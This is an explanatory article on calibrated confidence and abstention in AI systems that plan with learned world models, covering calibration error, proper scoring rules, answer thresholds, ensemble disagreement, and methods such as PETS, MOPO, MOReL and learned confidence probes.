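# Calibrated uncertainty and abstention in AI systems that plan with internal simulations

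## What does it mean for an AI system to know that it does not know?

Some AI systems choose actions by first predicting their results. A robot arm may simulate a push before it moves, and a language model working on a server may write out the likely effect of a command before running it. Where training data are sparse, a prediction can be badly wrong while looking no different from a good one. Researchers who work on calibration try to give each prediction a confidence that matches how often such predictions come true. Those who work on abstention study when confidence is too low to go ahead and the system should instead decline, say "I don't know", ask someone or gather more information. Weather forecasters, statisticians, roboticists and language-model researchers have all worked on parts of the problem.

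In this setting, a system "knows that it does not know" when it reports low confidence in the cases where it is likely to be wrong and acts differently as a result. This describes the system's behaviour and does not imply awareness.

### A cup with a hidden side

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a cup a short way across a table and leave it upright. Its camera shows only the near side of the cup. The cup may have a handle at the back that has caught on a heavy bottle, in which case a push will tip the cup over.

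The robot has a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a probability distribution, $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. Given the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, it assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward, a number for how well things went. Because the back of the cup is out of view, the robot can't observe $s_t$ directly and has to infer it from what it has seen and done so far, so its predictions start from a guess. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea, which is older than AI, to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting.

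A rollout is one imagined sequence of future states, produced by running the world model forward with each predicted state as the input to the next step. The planner compares imagined outcomes and picks an action. Typically it adds up the predicted rewards along each rollout, counting later ones for less, and averages these totals over many rollouts of the same plan. Suppose the cup stays upright in 90 of 100 rollouts of a low push and in 55 of 100 rollouts of a push near the rim. The planner picks the low push, and it is natural to call the robot 90% confident that the cup will stay upright.

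But that 90% is a frequency inside the simulation. All hundred rollouts come from one learned model, so they share its errors. If the training data contained no cups with handles, the count could still be 90, and the real success rate for pushes like this one might be 40%. Running another thousand rollouts would only measure the simulated frequency more precisely.

### Chance and ignorance

The push can fail for two different reasons. Friction between cup and table varies a little from one push to the next in ways the robot cannot sense, so identical pushes sometimes end differently. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world itself. The robot also does not know whether the handle is there, although the answer is fixed. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

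*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about the word but not the toss, and the 50% doesn't show this difference. The source of a system's doubt may not matter if it must act at once, but it does matter when the system can refuse, wait or look, because moving the camera can reduce doubt about the handle but not about the friction.

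The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the robot gets a sensor for surface friction, part of what had counted as chance turns out to be missing information. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a similar dispute over errors that persist because the chosen type of model cannot fit the world. Some researchers classify these errors as aleatoric because no amount of data removes them, while others object that a better type of model would.

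The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data could reduce, doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which a hidden fair coin determines the outcome in situation B and has no bearing on outcomes in situation A. If all the training examples come from A, a learner's uncertainty about B stays at one bit however many it collects, but a single example from B removes it entirely. Similarly, if the front of the cup carries no information about its back, a million more front views won't reduce the robot's uncertainty about the back, but one view from behind will remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces. A developer who sees error fall as more of the usual data comes in learns nothing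 about the second part.

### Comparing confidence with outcomes

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. The idea comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and counted how often it rained. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts, because one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

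The same procedure works for any system that attaches a number to its claims. Here is an invented record of 100 predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the predictions:

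$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of predictions (usually called a bin), $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean stated confidence within the bin. For the table this gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which recent language-model benchmarks often report, squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so the 20-point gap counts for more. The squared gaps average to 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 400 + 0.2 × 100 = 110, whose root is about 10.5 points. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written proofs in theoretical computer science, each model states its confidence in each of 398 proofs, and the outcome is whether an external verifier, a procedure that checks the proof, accepts it.

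Real systems state many different confidence levels, so both measures depend on how the evaluator groups predictions into bins. If all hundred predictions above go into one bin, only the averages remain, 68% stated confidence against 60% correct, and the RMS error drops from 10.5 to 8 points. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, uses bins of 100 predictions each, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 bins of equal width. Two published calibration errors may therefore not be comparable even when they have the same name.

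A worse problem is that a system can score perfectly on either measure and be useless. Sixty of the hundred predictions in the table are correct, so a system that assigned 60% confidence to every one would have a calibration error of zero. It would also give the same confidence to a cup in plain view as to a cup wedged behind a bottle, leaving the planner unable to tell which push to avoid. Confidence must also be higher on the predictions that turn out right than on those that turn out wrong, a property usually called discrimination or refinement.

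### Scoring that rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score picks up both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. (Brier's original 1950 version sums over all classes and runs from 0 to 2; the version here runs from 0 to 1.)

Suppose the true probability that the cup stays upright is $p$ and the system reports $r$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-r)^2$, and otherwise it is $r^2$. The expected penalty is

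$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the report $r$, so the system minimizes its expected penalty by reporting $r = p$, which makes $(r-p)^2$ zero. If $p = 0.6$, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report of 60%, 0.28 for a report of 80% and 0.40 for a report of certainty.

A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Not every reasonable-looking score is proper. If the Brier score used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, then for $p$ = 0.6 the honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.48 and a claim of certainty would have 0.40, so the system would score better by exaggerating. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy had defined the class of proper rules by 1968. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative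 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper, as is the Brier score. It is much harsher on confident mistakes, since a false claim made with complete certainty gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

The Brier score for the table is 0.175. The system that always says 60% scores 0.24. This matches the formula $q(1-q)$, which *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models' successes can be predicted, gives for a forecaster that always states the base rate $q$. The Brier score therefore ranks the two systems in the opposite order from calibration error, and its ranking is the sensible one for a planner.

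The score of 0.175 is the sum of a calibration part (0.011), which is the square of the RMS calibration error, and a refinement part (0.164), which measures how far each group still mixes right claims with wrong ones. This split is exact only if every claim in a bin has the same stated confidence. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states this condition formally and extends the result to all proper scoring rules. The calibration part is easier to repair. A developer who sees that claims made with 80% confidence come true 60% of the time can relabel them as 60%, and relabelling every row this way would lower the score to 0.164. Relabelling can't help the system that says 60% every time, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish any claim from another. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting calibration error together with a proper score largely for this reason.

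### When to answer

Confidence becomes useful once there is a rule for acting on it. Let a right answer score +1, a wrong one −$c$ and an abstention 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$. This beats abstaining when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If errors carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a guess is always worth making. The threshold is 50% when the error penalty $c$ is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the general rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case.

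For the robot, $c$ depends on what is in the cup. An empty paper cup might have $c$ = 0.5, so a push is worth trying if the robot is more than 33% confident it will succeed. A full cup of coffee beside a laptop might have $c$ = 19, which raises the threshold to 95%. A robot with 90% confidence should therefore push the paper cup but not the coffee, and we can't say whether it knows enough to act until someone sets $c$.

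If abstaining is worth $a$ instead of 0, the same algebra gives a threshold of $(a+c)/(1+c)$. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 0.1 each time it stops, because stopping holds up a production line. With $c$ = 3, it should act when its confidence is above 72.5%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose testing language models with no penalty for wrong answers and partial credit $t$ for abstaining. Their scheme has $c$ = 0 and $a = t$, so the threshold is $t$. They point out that 75% credit for abstaining leads to the same strategy as a penalty of 3 for errors.

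All of this assumes that the $p$ in the rule is the real probability. If $c$ = 3, a system that states 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time will calculate that each answer is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so it will answer. Each answer is actually worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining would have been better on average.

The second row of the table is this case. Under the 75% threshold, the system acts on its 95% and 80% claims. The 95% claims earn 36 − 3 × 4 = 24 points and the 80% claims lose 12, for a total of 12. If it had stated 60% on those twenty 80% claims, it would have abstained on them and scored 24. The 50% row is also miscalibrated, by 10 points, but this doesn't change the score because 50% and the true 40% both fall below 75%. It would lower the score at any penalty between about 0.67 and 1, where the threshold lies between 40% and 50%, because the system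 would answer those claims and lose points on average. Calibration error averages over gaps like these whether or not they change a decision. The always-60% system never reaches the threshold and scores 0, which is worse than the miscalibrated system but much better than answering everything (−60).

A good estimate of $p$ is not enough if the system does not use it. According to Moon, a system can follow a stated threshold only if it is allowed to abstain, compares the threshold with its probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability. This can be partly tested from the outside. If a system's beliefs stay fixed, raising the threshold can only remove answers, so a question it declines at 50% should not get an answer at 90%. The small open language models that Moon tested violated this kind of consistency, one of them on up to 40% of the questions.

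### Why planning makes this harder

So far the predictions have been a fixed list, with the confidence attached afterwards. A planner instead makes its own list by searching through possible pushes, and it acts on the push with the best predicted outcome. This means the system chooses which of its predictions to rely on.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses that calibration is a property of a confidence measure on a particular set of cases. A measure can therefore be well calibrated on the whole set and badly calibrated on part of it. In the 95% row, 36 of 40 pushes succeeded. Suppose that 5 of the 40 cups were half-hidden and that 4 of those fell. Accuracy is then 20% on the half-hidden cups and 100% on the others, while the row as a whole looks nearly calibrated. If the planner's search keeps selecting pushes on half-hidden cups, only about 20% of them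 will succeed. This may well happen, because picking the push with the highest predicted score favours both good pushes and pushes that the world model overrates.

Acting can also take the system into conditions where no one has tested it. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random and its performance collapsed. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains that engineers validate self-driving vehicles under particular assumptions about weather and sensors, and that accurate prediction alone does not reveal when those assumptions stop holding. The robot needs to be calibrated on the pushes its planner would actually choose, and those change whenever someone changes the planner or the world model.

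## How can a simulator signal that it has left what it learned?

A calibration record describes pushes a robot has already made, but its planner may choose different ones in the future. The robot therefore also needs a warning that it can compute for each new prediction before it acts. The warning should rise when the prediction has thin support, meaning that the training data provide little information about the situation and action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, propose that hallucinations concentrate where support is thin. They define a hallucination as a rollout that stays visually fluent while it drifts away from what would really happen, so the warning cannot be based on how the predicted images look.

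Researchers mostly detect when a simulator has left what it learned by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ, or by training a model to output a confidence alongside each prediction. Rollouts tend to get less accurate the longer they run, and both methods have to account for this.

### How errors compound

Suppose each step of a rollout has a 95% chance of being accurate enough to use, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 20 steps of a rollout are accurate is

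$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that a rollout contains no errors is 77% after 5 steps, 60% after 10, and 8% after 50. To keep a 20-step rollout 90% reliable, the model would need to be right 99.5% of the time at each step.

Errors at different steps are not independent in practice, so the share of rollouts that stay accurate can be higher or lower than independence implies. If the same 5% of rollouts go wrong at every step, 95% are accurate throughout. If a different 5% go wrong at each step, every rollout contains an error after 20 steps. With a one-step accuracy of 95%, the share of 20-step rollouts without errors can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

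The 95% may not hold up in a rollout either. Developers usually measure one-step accuracy by starting each prediction from a real recorded state, but in a rollout the model starts from its own last output. If it predicts a cup that has sunk slightly into the table, the next step begins from a state that no camera has recorded and for which the model has little nearby training data. Zidan and colleagues list this compounding error among the persistent problems of world models.

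A planner can limit the damage by carrying out only the first action of its best plan, observing the result and planning again, a procedure called model predictive control. Each observation replaces an imagined state with an observed one. But the choice of first action depends on the imagined rest of the plan, so the planner can still choose a push that starts well and ends with the cup on the floor.

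### Ensemble disagreement

To measure ensemble disagreement, a developer trains several models on the same task, each from different random weights and often on a different random resample of the data. At planning time, every model predicts the result of the same action from the same state, and the planner measures how much their predictions differ.

Suppose the training data contain thousands of pushes on cups and none on wine glasses. Five models predict how far each object will slide:

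| Object | Five predictions (cm) | Mean | Variance | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Wine glass | 1.5, 4.0, 7.0, 10.0, 12.5 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 11.0 |

The models agree about the cup because the same data constrain all their predictions. The data don't constrain their predictions about the wine glass, so each model extrapolates differently, depending on its starting weights and the order of its training data. A large spread is therefore evidence that the training data cover a case poorly. A small spread is weaker evidence of good coverage, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

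Spread can also come from chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduces PETS, a planner that can separate the two sources. It has five models, each of which outputs a bell curve over next states instead of a single prediction. For every candidate plan, PETS simulates 20 imagined futures, called particles, from the current state. At each step, a particle draws its next state at random from the curve of one of the models.

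In one version of PETS, each particle stays with the same model for the whole rollout. The spread of the final states $s$ then splits into two parts:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \operatorname{mean}_b\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{p \in b}(s^p)\bigr], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \operatorname{Var}_b\bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{p \in b}(s^p)\bigr],$$

where $b$ runs over the models and $p$ over the particles that belong to a model. If friction varies from push to push, each model's particles scatter, but the five averages stay close together. With the wine glass, each model's particles may land in a tight cluster while the clusters sit 11 cm apart.

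A model that can output only a single bell curve cannot represent two separate likely outcomes. If a tall glass may either slide or topple, the model's best guess will fall somewhere between the two, at an outcome that almost never happens.

### The early planners, 2018 to 2020

The next three systems are older, but later work still uses their formulas. PETS scored each plan by its average reward over the 20 particles, so it could choose a plan on which the models disagreed if the average was high enough. It still matched PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model, in fewer than 100 trials on four simulated control tasks. On one of them, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less experience than PPO.

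Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of networks that output point predictions, and a single network of that kind. So representing chance helped more than representing ignorance, at least on tasks where the system kept collecting new data.

In 2020 two groups studied a harder setting, offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from a fixed log and can't collect more data. Both used the world model to train a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Training runs many imagined rollouts and adjusts the policy towards actions that scored well, so it does the planner's comparison of actions in advance. Like the planner, it favours movements that the model scores too highly, which researchers call model exploitation, and here no real trial corrects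 the mistake.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ estimates the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error is penalised. Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's expected total reward in reality is at least as high as in the penalised simulation.

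The $\lambda$ in the proof is very large. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), $\lambda$ is 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. A model error of 0.01 would then cancel almost all of the largest reward a step can give. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead.

Yu and colleagues also have to replace $u$ with an estimate, because computing the true error requires knowing the true dynamics. They train an ensemble of probabilistic models and use the largest spread that any one member predicts, $u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a) \rVert_F$. This doesn't measure disagreement between the models, so if five models each predicted a narrow curve around a different answer, as with the wine glass, the penalty would be small. Chua and colleagues had already warned that a probabilistic network's variance takes arbitrary values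 on inputs unlike its training data, which is where the penalty is needed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee and justify it by its empirical results.

On 11 of 12 combinations of simulated robot and data log, the method scored higher with the penalty than without it. The exception was a one-legged hopper learning from fairly expert data, which scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Simply copying the logged behaviour scored 112. In another test, a half-cheetah had to jump although the log contained only running. The best episode in the log scored 1,809 points, while the policy scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without. The penalty therefore did not confine the policy to what the log contained.

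Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, do use disagreement. They train four models and take the largest gap between any two of their predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert_2.$$

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system treats the state and action as unknown, and the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT. The rollout can never leave HALT, and each further step earns a low reward, $-\kappa$.

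An invented example shows how differently the penalty and HALT behave. It compares two ten-step plans. The bold plan earns 1 point per step, with an uncertainty of 0.1 at every step except step 4, where it is 2. The cautious plan earns 0.6 points per step, with an uncertainty of 0.1 throughout. Both methods use the same uncertainty values, rewards are not discounted, and $\lambda$, $\kappa$ and the threshold all equal 1.

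| Plan | No safeguard | Penalty | HALT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 10 | 7.1 | −2 |
| Cautious | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The bold plan loses 2.9 points under the penalty and still wins. Under HALT it keeps its first four points but loses one for each of the six remaining steps, so it no longer wins. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage of the penalty, since a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. Whether that is wise depends on what can happen at step 4, because crossing an unfamiliar patch of floor is usually recoverable but tipping over a full glass isn't.

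Kidambi and colleagues also prove that a policy's value in their pessimistic simulation can't exceed its real value by more than a certain margin. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a model error of up to 0.01 in the known region, one term of that margin is 198 points, almost the full range of total reward, which runs from −100 to 100. Their experiments give better evidence, because the simulated value never substantially exceeded the real one as training went on. Policies trained without the safeguard often collapsed after a few hundred updates.

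On the same 12 combinations, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah logs and lower on the other eight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning signal, because the two systems also train their policies with different algorithms. Safeguards don't make up for a poor log. For example, when the data came from random movements instead of a partly trained policy, MOReL's score on a simulated four-legged robot fell from 3,663 to 1,001.

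*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a version of MOPO's penalty for real robots, aimed at epistemic uncertainty. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses its uncertainty estimate to weight each piece of imagined data in training.

### Seeking uncertainty out and throwing it away

A system that can still collect data has a use for disagreement beyond caution, because a place where the models disagree is a place where new data would teach them something. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use one disagreement signal for both purposes. They start from DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it, and add five small networks. Each predicts a compressed code of the next camera image from the current state and action. The signal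 is the variance of the five predictions:

$$u(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\lVert f_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t) \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad K = 5,$$

where $\bar f$ is their mean. In one dimension this is the variance column of the table above.

During policy training, Liu and colleagues add $u$, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. MOPO instead subtracts its uncertainty term, because it has only logged data and can't explore uncertain regions as this agent can. The bonus shrinks as the agent explores, since the networks' predictions for a region converge once they have enough data from it. It also shrinks for pure noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the error never goes away. The five networks all converge on the same average prediction for static, so their disagreement falls even though their error doesn't.

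The same signal decides which imagined rollouts the policy may learn from. A plain cut-off would throw away every long rollout, because uncertainty normally rises with depth. So the system keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the uncertainty at each depth $t$, and flags a step when

$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t.$$

The method discards a rollout if at least 25% of its steps are flagged, so a ten-step rollout can have two flagged steps but not three. This keeps rollouts that only briefly enter unfamiliar states. A version that used the same mean and standard deviation at every depth did worse.

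Liu and colleagues tested the system on simulated motorway driving, robot control from camera images, Atari games and maze navigation. In the driving test it covered 502 metres against 391 for DreamerV3 and earned 27% more reward. Its crash intensity was also about 25% higher, roughly in proportion to the extra distance, so it did not crash less per metre. On six control tasks it averaged 608 points, against 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for the best competitor, and it came first in four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose the control tasks and the games because DreamerV3 was weak on them, so the gains may be smaller on tasks where DreamerV3 already does well.

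In the driving test, the exploration bonus and the filter each beat DreamerV3 when used alone, and the combination did best. These scores are for the whole agent, so they are only indirect evidence that the filter removes inaccurate rollouts. The threshold is also relative to a running mean, which is high early in training, when most rollouts are poor, so few of them exceed it.

Disagreement alone also doesn't give the probability $p$ needed for the rule of acting when $p > c/(1+c)$. A variance of 19.6, for example, is not a probability. A developer can still set a threshold on disagreement by adjusting it until the robot behaves well, or by using conformal prediction to choose it from past errors.

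### Training a model to output its confidence

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, train a world model to give such a probability directly. Their method, C3, works with video models, which take a camera image and a sequence of robot actions and generate the frames that should follow. It has four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a grid of numbers, called the latent space, that is much smaller than the image.
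2. The video model takes this grid and the planned actions and generates the compressed version of the future frames.
3. A probe, a smaller network that reads the video model's internal activations, outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each number in the generated grid.
4. A decoder turns the generated grid back into video and the confidences into a heat map.

The confidence $\hat q$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the generated number $\hat x$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the number $x^*$ that the real video would produce. The real video is available during training, so each generated number gets a label $y$, which is 1 if $|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The probe is trained to minimize the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$. This is a proper scoring rule, so the probe does best by outputting the true probability.

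Mei and colleagues built three versions. One uses a single fixed $\varepsilon$. Another gives a probability for each range of error sizes. The most flexible takes $\varepsilon$ as an input, so a user can ask for confidence at a strict or a loose standard. Switching to the logarithmic scoring rule barely changed the calibration error.

Working in the latent space saves computation, but it produces a grid of confidences that people can't read. The video decoder can't turn this grid directly into a meaningful picture, because it expects compressed pictures as input. Mei and colleagues therefore encode plain red, green and blue frames, blend the encoded colours according to the confidence, and decode the blend. According to the project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, blue marks areas where the model is confident that the video is accurate, green marks areas where it is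 confident that the video is inaccurate, and red marks areas where it is unsure. A viewer who looks only for red will therefore miss the areas that the model is confident are inaccurate.

In one generated video, a green object suddenly appears in the robot's gripper as it tries to lift a pot. The heat map turns red there and also behind the robot's arm, where the camera can't see. The map shows where the prediction is doubtful but not why, because a single probability doesn't distinguish a hidden object from a random outcome.

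Mei and colleagues tested calibration on two sets of real robot recordings and on a robot of their own. The first set, Bridge, shows one type of arm in 24 environments, and calibration errors on its 110 test recordings were low for all three versions. The second, DROID, covers another arm, more varied tasks and several camera views. For the robot test, they recorded a Bridge-type arm in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or look of the gripper one at a time, with ten recordings for each change.

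| Test | Recordings | Expected calibration error | Maximum error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROID | 83 | 7.3 points | 17.4 points |
| Changed kitchen | 50 | 10.0 points | 17.1 points |

A 10-point error in scenes unlike the training data is a good result, but the method doesn't guarantee it. A proper scoring rule rewards calibrated confidence on the training distribution, and Mei and colleagues state that the theory doesn't extend beyond it. Ten recordings per change is also little evidence, since the thousands of image patches in one video are not independent tests. The tests also used recorded robot actions rather than actions a planner had chosen because the video model made them look good.

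The probe's results are weaker on discrimination, meaning higher confidence where the prediction is right. The correlation between confidence and actual error should be strongly negative. It was −0.37 for the fixed-$\varepsilon$ version and −0.17 for the flexible one on Bridge, and −0.15 on DROID. For the version with size ranges, it was positive until Mei and colleagues restricted it to small errors. Most patches of a generated video are nearly right, so a probe can be well calibrated overall but only modestly able to separate good patches from bad ones.

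Calibration also depends on how the model generates its video. When Mei and colleagues used diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level during generation, the expected calibration error rose to about 33 points and the model became far too cautious. They add that in long videos the model may lose track of an uncertain patch once the frame that caused the uncertainty has dropped out of its memory.

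### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

A confidence estimate should reflect how far ahead the model is looking. Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, build this into pre-training, when a world model learns from large collections of video before it is adapted to a robot. These videos usually don't include a record of actions, so many futures are possible from each frame, and a model trained to predict only one has no single correct answer to learn.

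Their model is a probabilistic ensemble that predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An added training loss encourages the variance of its predictions to grow with that distance. After fine-tuning for control, the model outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

Liu and colleagues measure how fast uncertainty usually grows and flag whatever exceeds that rate, whereas Wan and colleagues train the model so that its uncertainty grows with prediction distance. Training in this growth is a sensible default, but it is sometimes wrong because uncertainty can also shrink. It is hard to predict where a marble dropped into a bowl will be after half a second, but easy to predict where it will be after a minute, because it will have settled at the bottom. A loss that always rewards more variance further ahead would push the model toward too much uncertainty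 in such cases. Better control scores also don't establish that the variances match the actual errors at each prediction distance, as calibration requires.

### Comparing the prediction with what happened

All the signals so far are available before the robot acts, and they cannot detect some faults. If a joint slips and rotates every movement by a few degrees, the table, the cup and the commands still look ordinary, so an ensemble's predictions will agree and a confidence probe will give a high score. The fault can be detected only after the robot moves, when the next image differs from the prediction.

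The size of the difference between predicted and observed movement is an unreliable signal of a fault because it also includes the model's own error. It may even shrink when the robot is faulty, since a weakened motor moves the arm less and smaller movements are easier to predict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, keep only the part of the difference that a distorted command could have caused. For each kind of distortion, such as a rotation or a change of strength, they calculate how the model's prediction would shift, then measure how much of the observed difference lies in that direction.

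In tests on 254 distortions, the signal beat the raw difference by up to 0.38 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The system can also estimate the distortion and correct for it, which raised success from 65% to 86% on a simulated pushing task. On a real robot arm with an offset that its joint sensors did not register, the reaching error fell from about 36 mm to between 3 and 5.5 mm.

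The signal appears only after the robot has made some faulty movements, and only for kinds of fault that the designers listed. Li and colleagues also prove that a distortion smaller than the normal variation between sessions cannot be detected within one session, however many runs the robot makes.

### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra training | Extra computation | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
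| Disagreement between full models (Chua and colleagues, Kidambi and colleagues) | Four or five complete world models | 20 particles per plan in PETS; four predictions per step in MOReL | A spread, in the units of the state |
| Disagreement between small add-on networks (Liu and colleagues) | One world model and five two-layer networks | Five small predictions per step | A spread, in the units of the image code |
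| Learned confidence (Mei and colleagues) | One video model and one probe | One run of the probe alongside the video model | A probability for each part of the frame |
| Prediction against observation (Li and colleagues) | None, but some fault-free runs for calibration | One derivative of the model for each kind of distortion | An estimate of the distortion, with error bars |

Running five copies of the small networks used in 2018 took a manageable amount of compute, and more copies would have added little. Liu and colleagues found that performance rose when they went from three add-on networks to five and hardly changed with seven or ten. Their add-on networks need little compute because they predict only one step ahead from a state that the main model has already computed. Liu and colleagues also skipped the random resampling of data, since different starting weights alone gave enough variety.

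Ensembles need much more memory and computation for video models, many of which have billions of parameters. Five copies need five times as much of both as one, which Mei and colleagues consider impractical. Instead, they generated several videos from one model and used the variation among them as the warning. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the actual error, slightly stronger than the 0.36 (in absolute value) of their own probe, but measuring it required generating each video several times. It also differs from ensemble disagreement, because every video came from the same weights.

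## Why can more simulation leave a system confidently wrong?

A planner can rerun its simulation when a prediction is uncertain, and this is usually easier than pushing real cups. Whether it helps depends on the source of the error, because every rollout shares the world model's mistakes.

### Noise shrinks and bias stays

Suppose a push has the true value $v$, and the average of infinitely many rollouts would be $v + \Delta$. The difference $\Delta$ is the world model's bias. If the planner averages $R$ rollouts, the expected squared error of its estimate is

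$$\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one rollout to the next. Only the second term falls as $R$ grows.

Now suppose the robot can choose between two pushes. The slow push keeps the cup upright 80% of the time, both in the simulation and in reality. The fast push succeeds 90% of the time in the simulation but only 40% of the time in reality, because the world model leaves out the handle. The robot simulates each push $R$ times and picks the one with more successes, breaking ties with a coin toss.

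| Rollouts of each push | Typical sampling error for the fast push | Chance of picking the fast push | Real success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 points | 55% | 58% |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 73% | 51% |
| 100 | 3 points | 98% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | almost 100% | 40% |

The more this robot simulates, the worse it does. With one rollout per push, it picks the slow push almost half the time by chance. With 1,000, it almost always picks the fast one, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that push's success rate runs from 88% to 92%, far above the real 40%.

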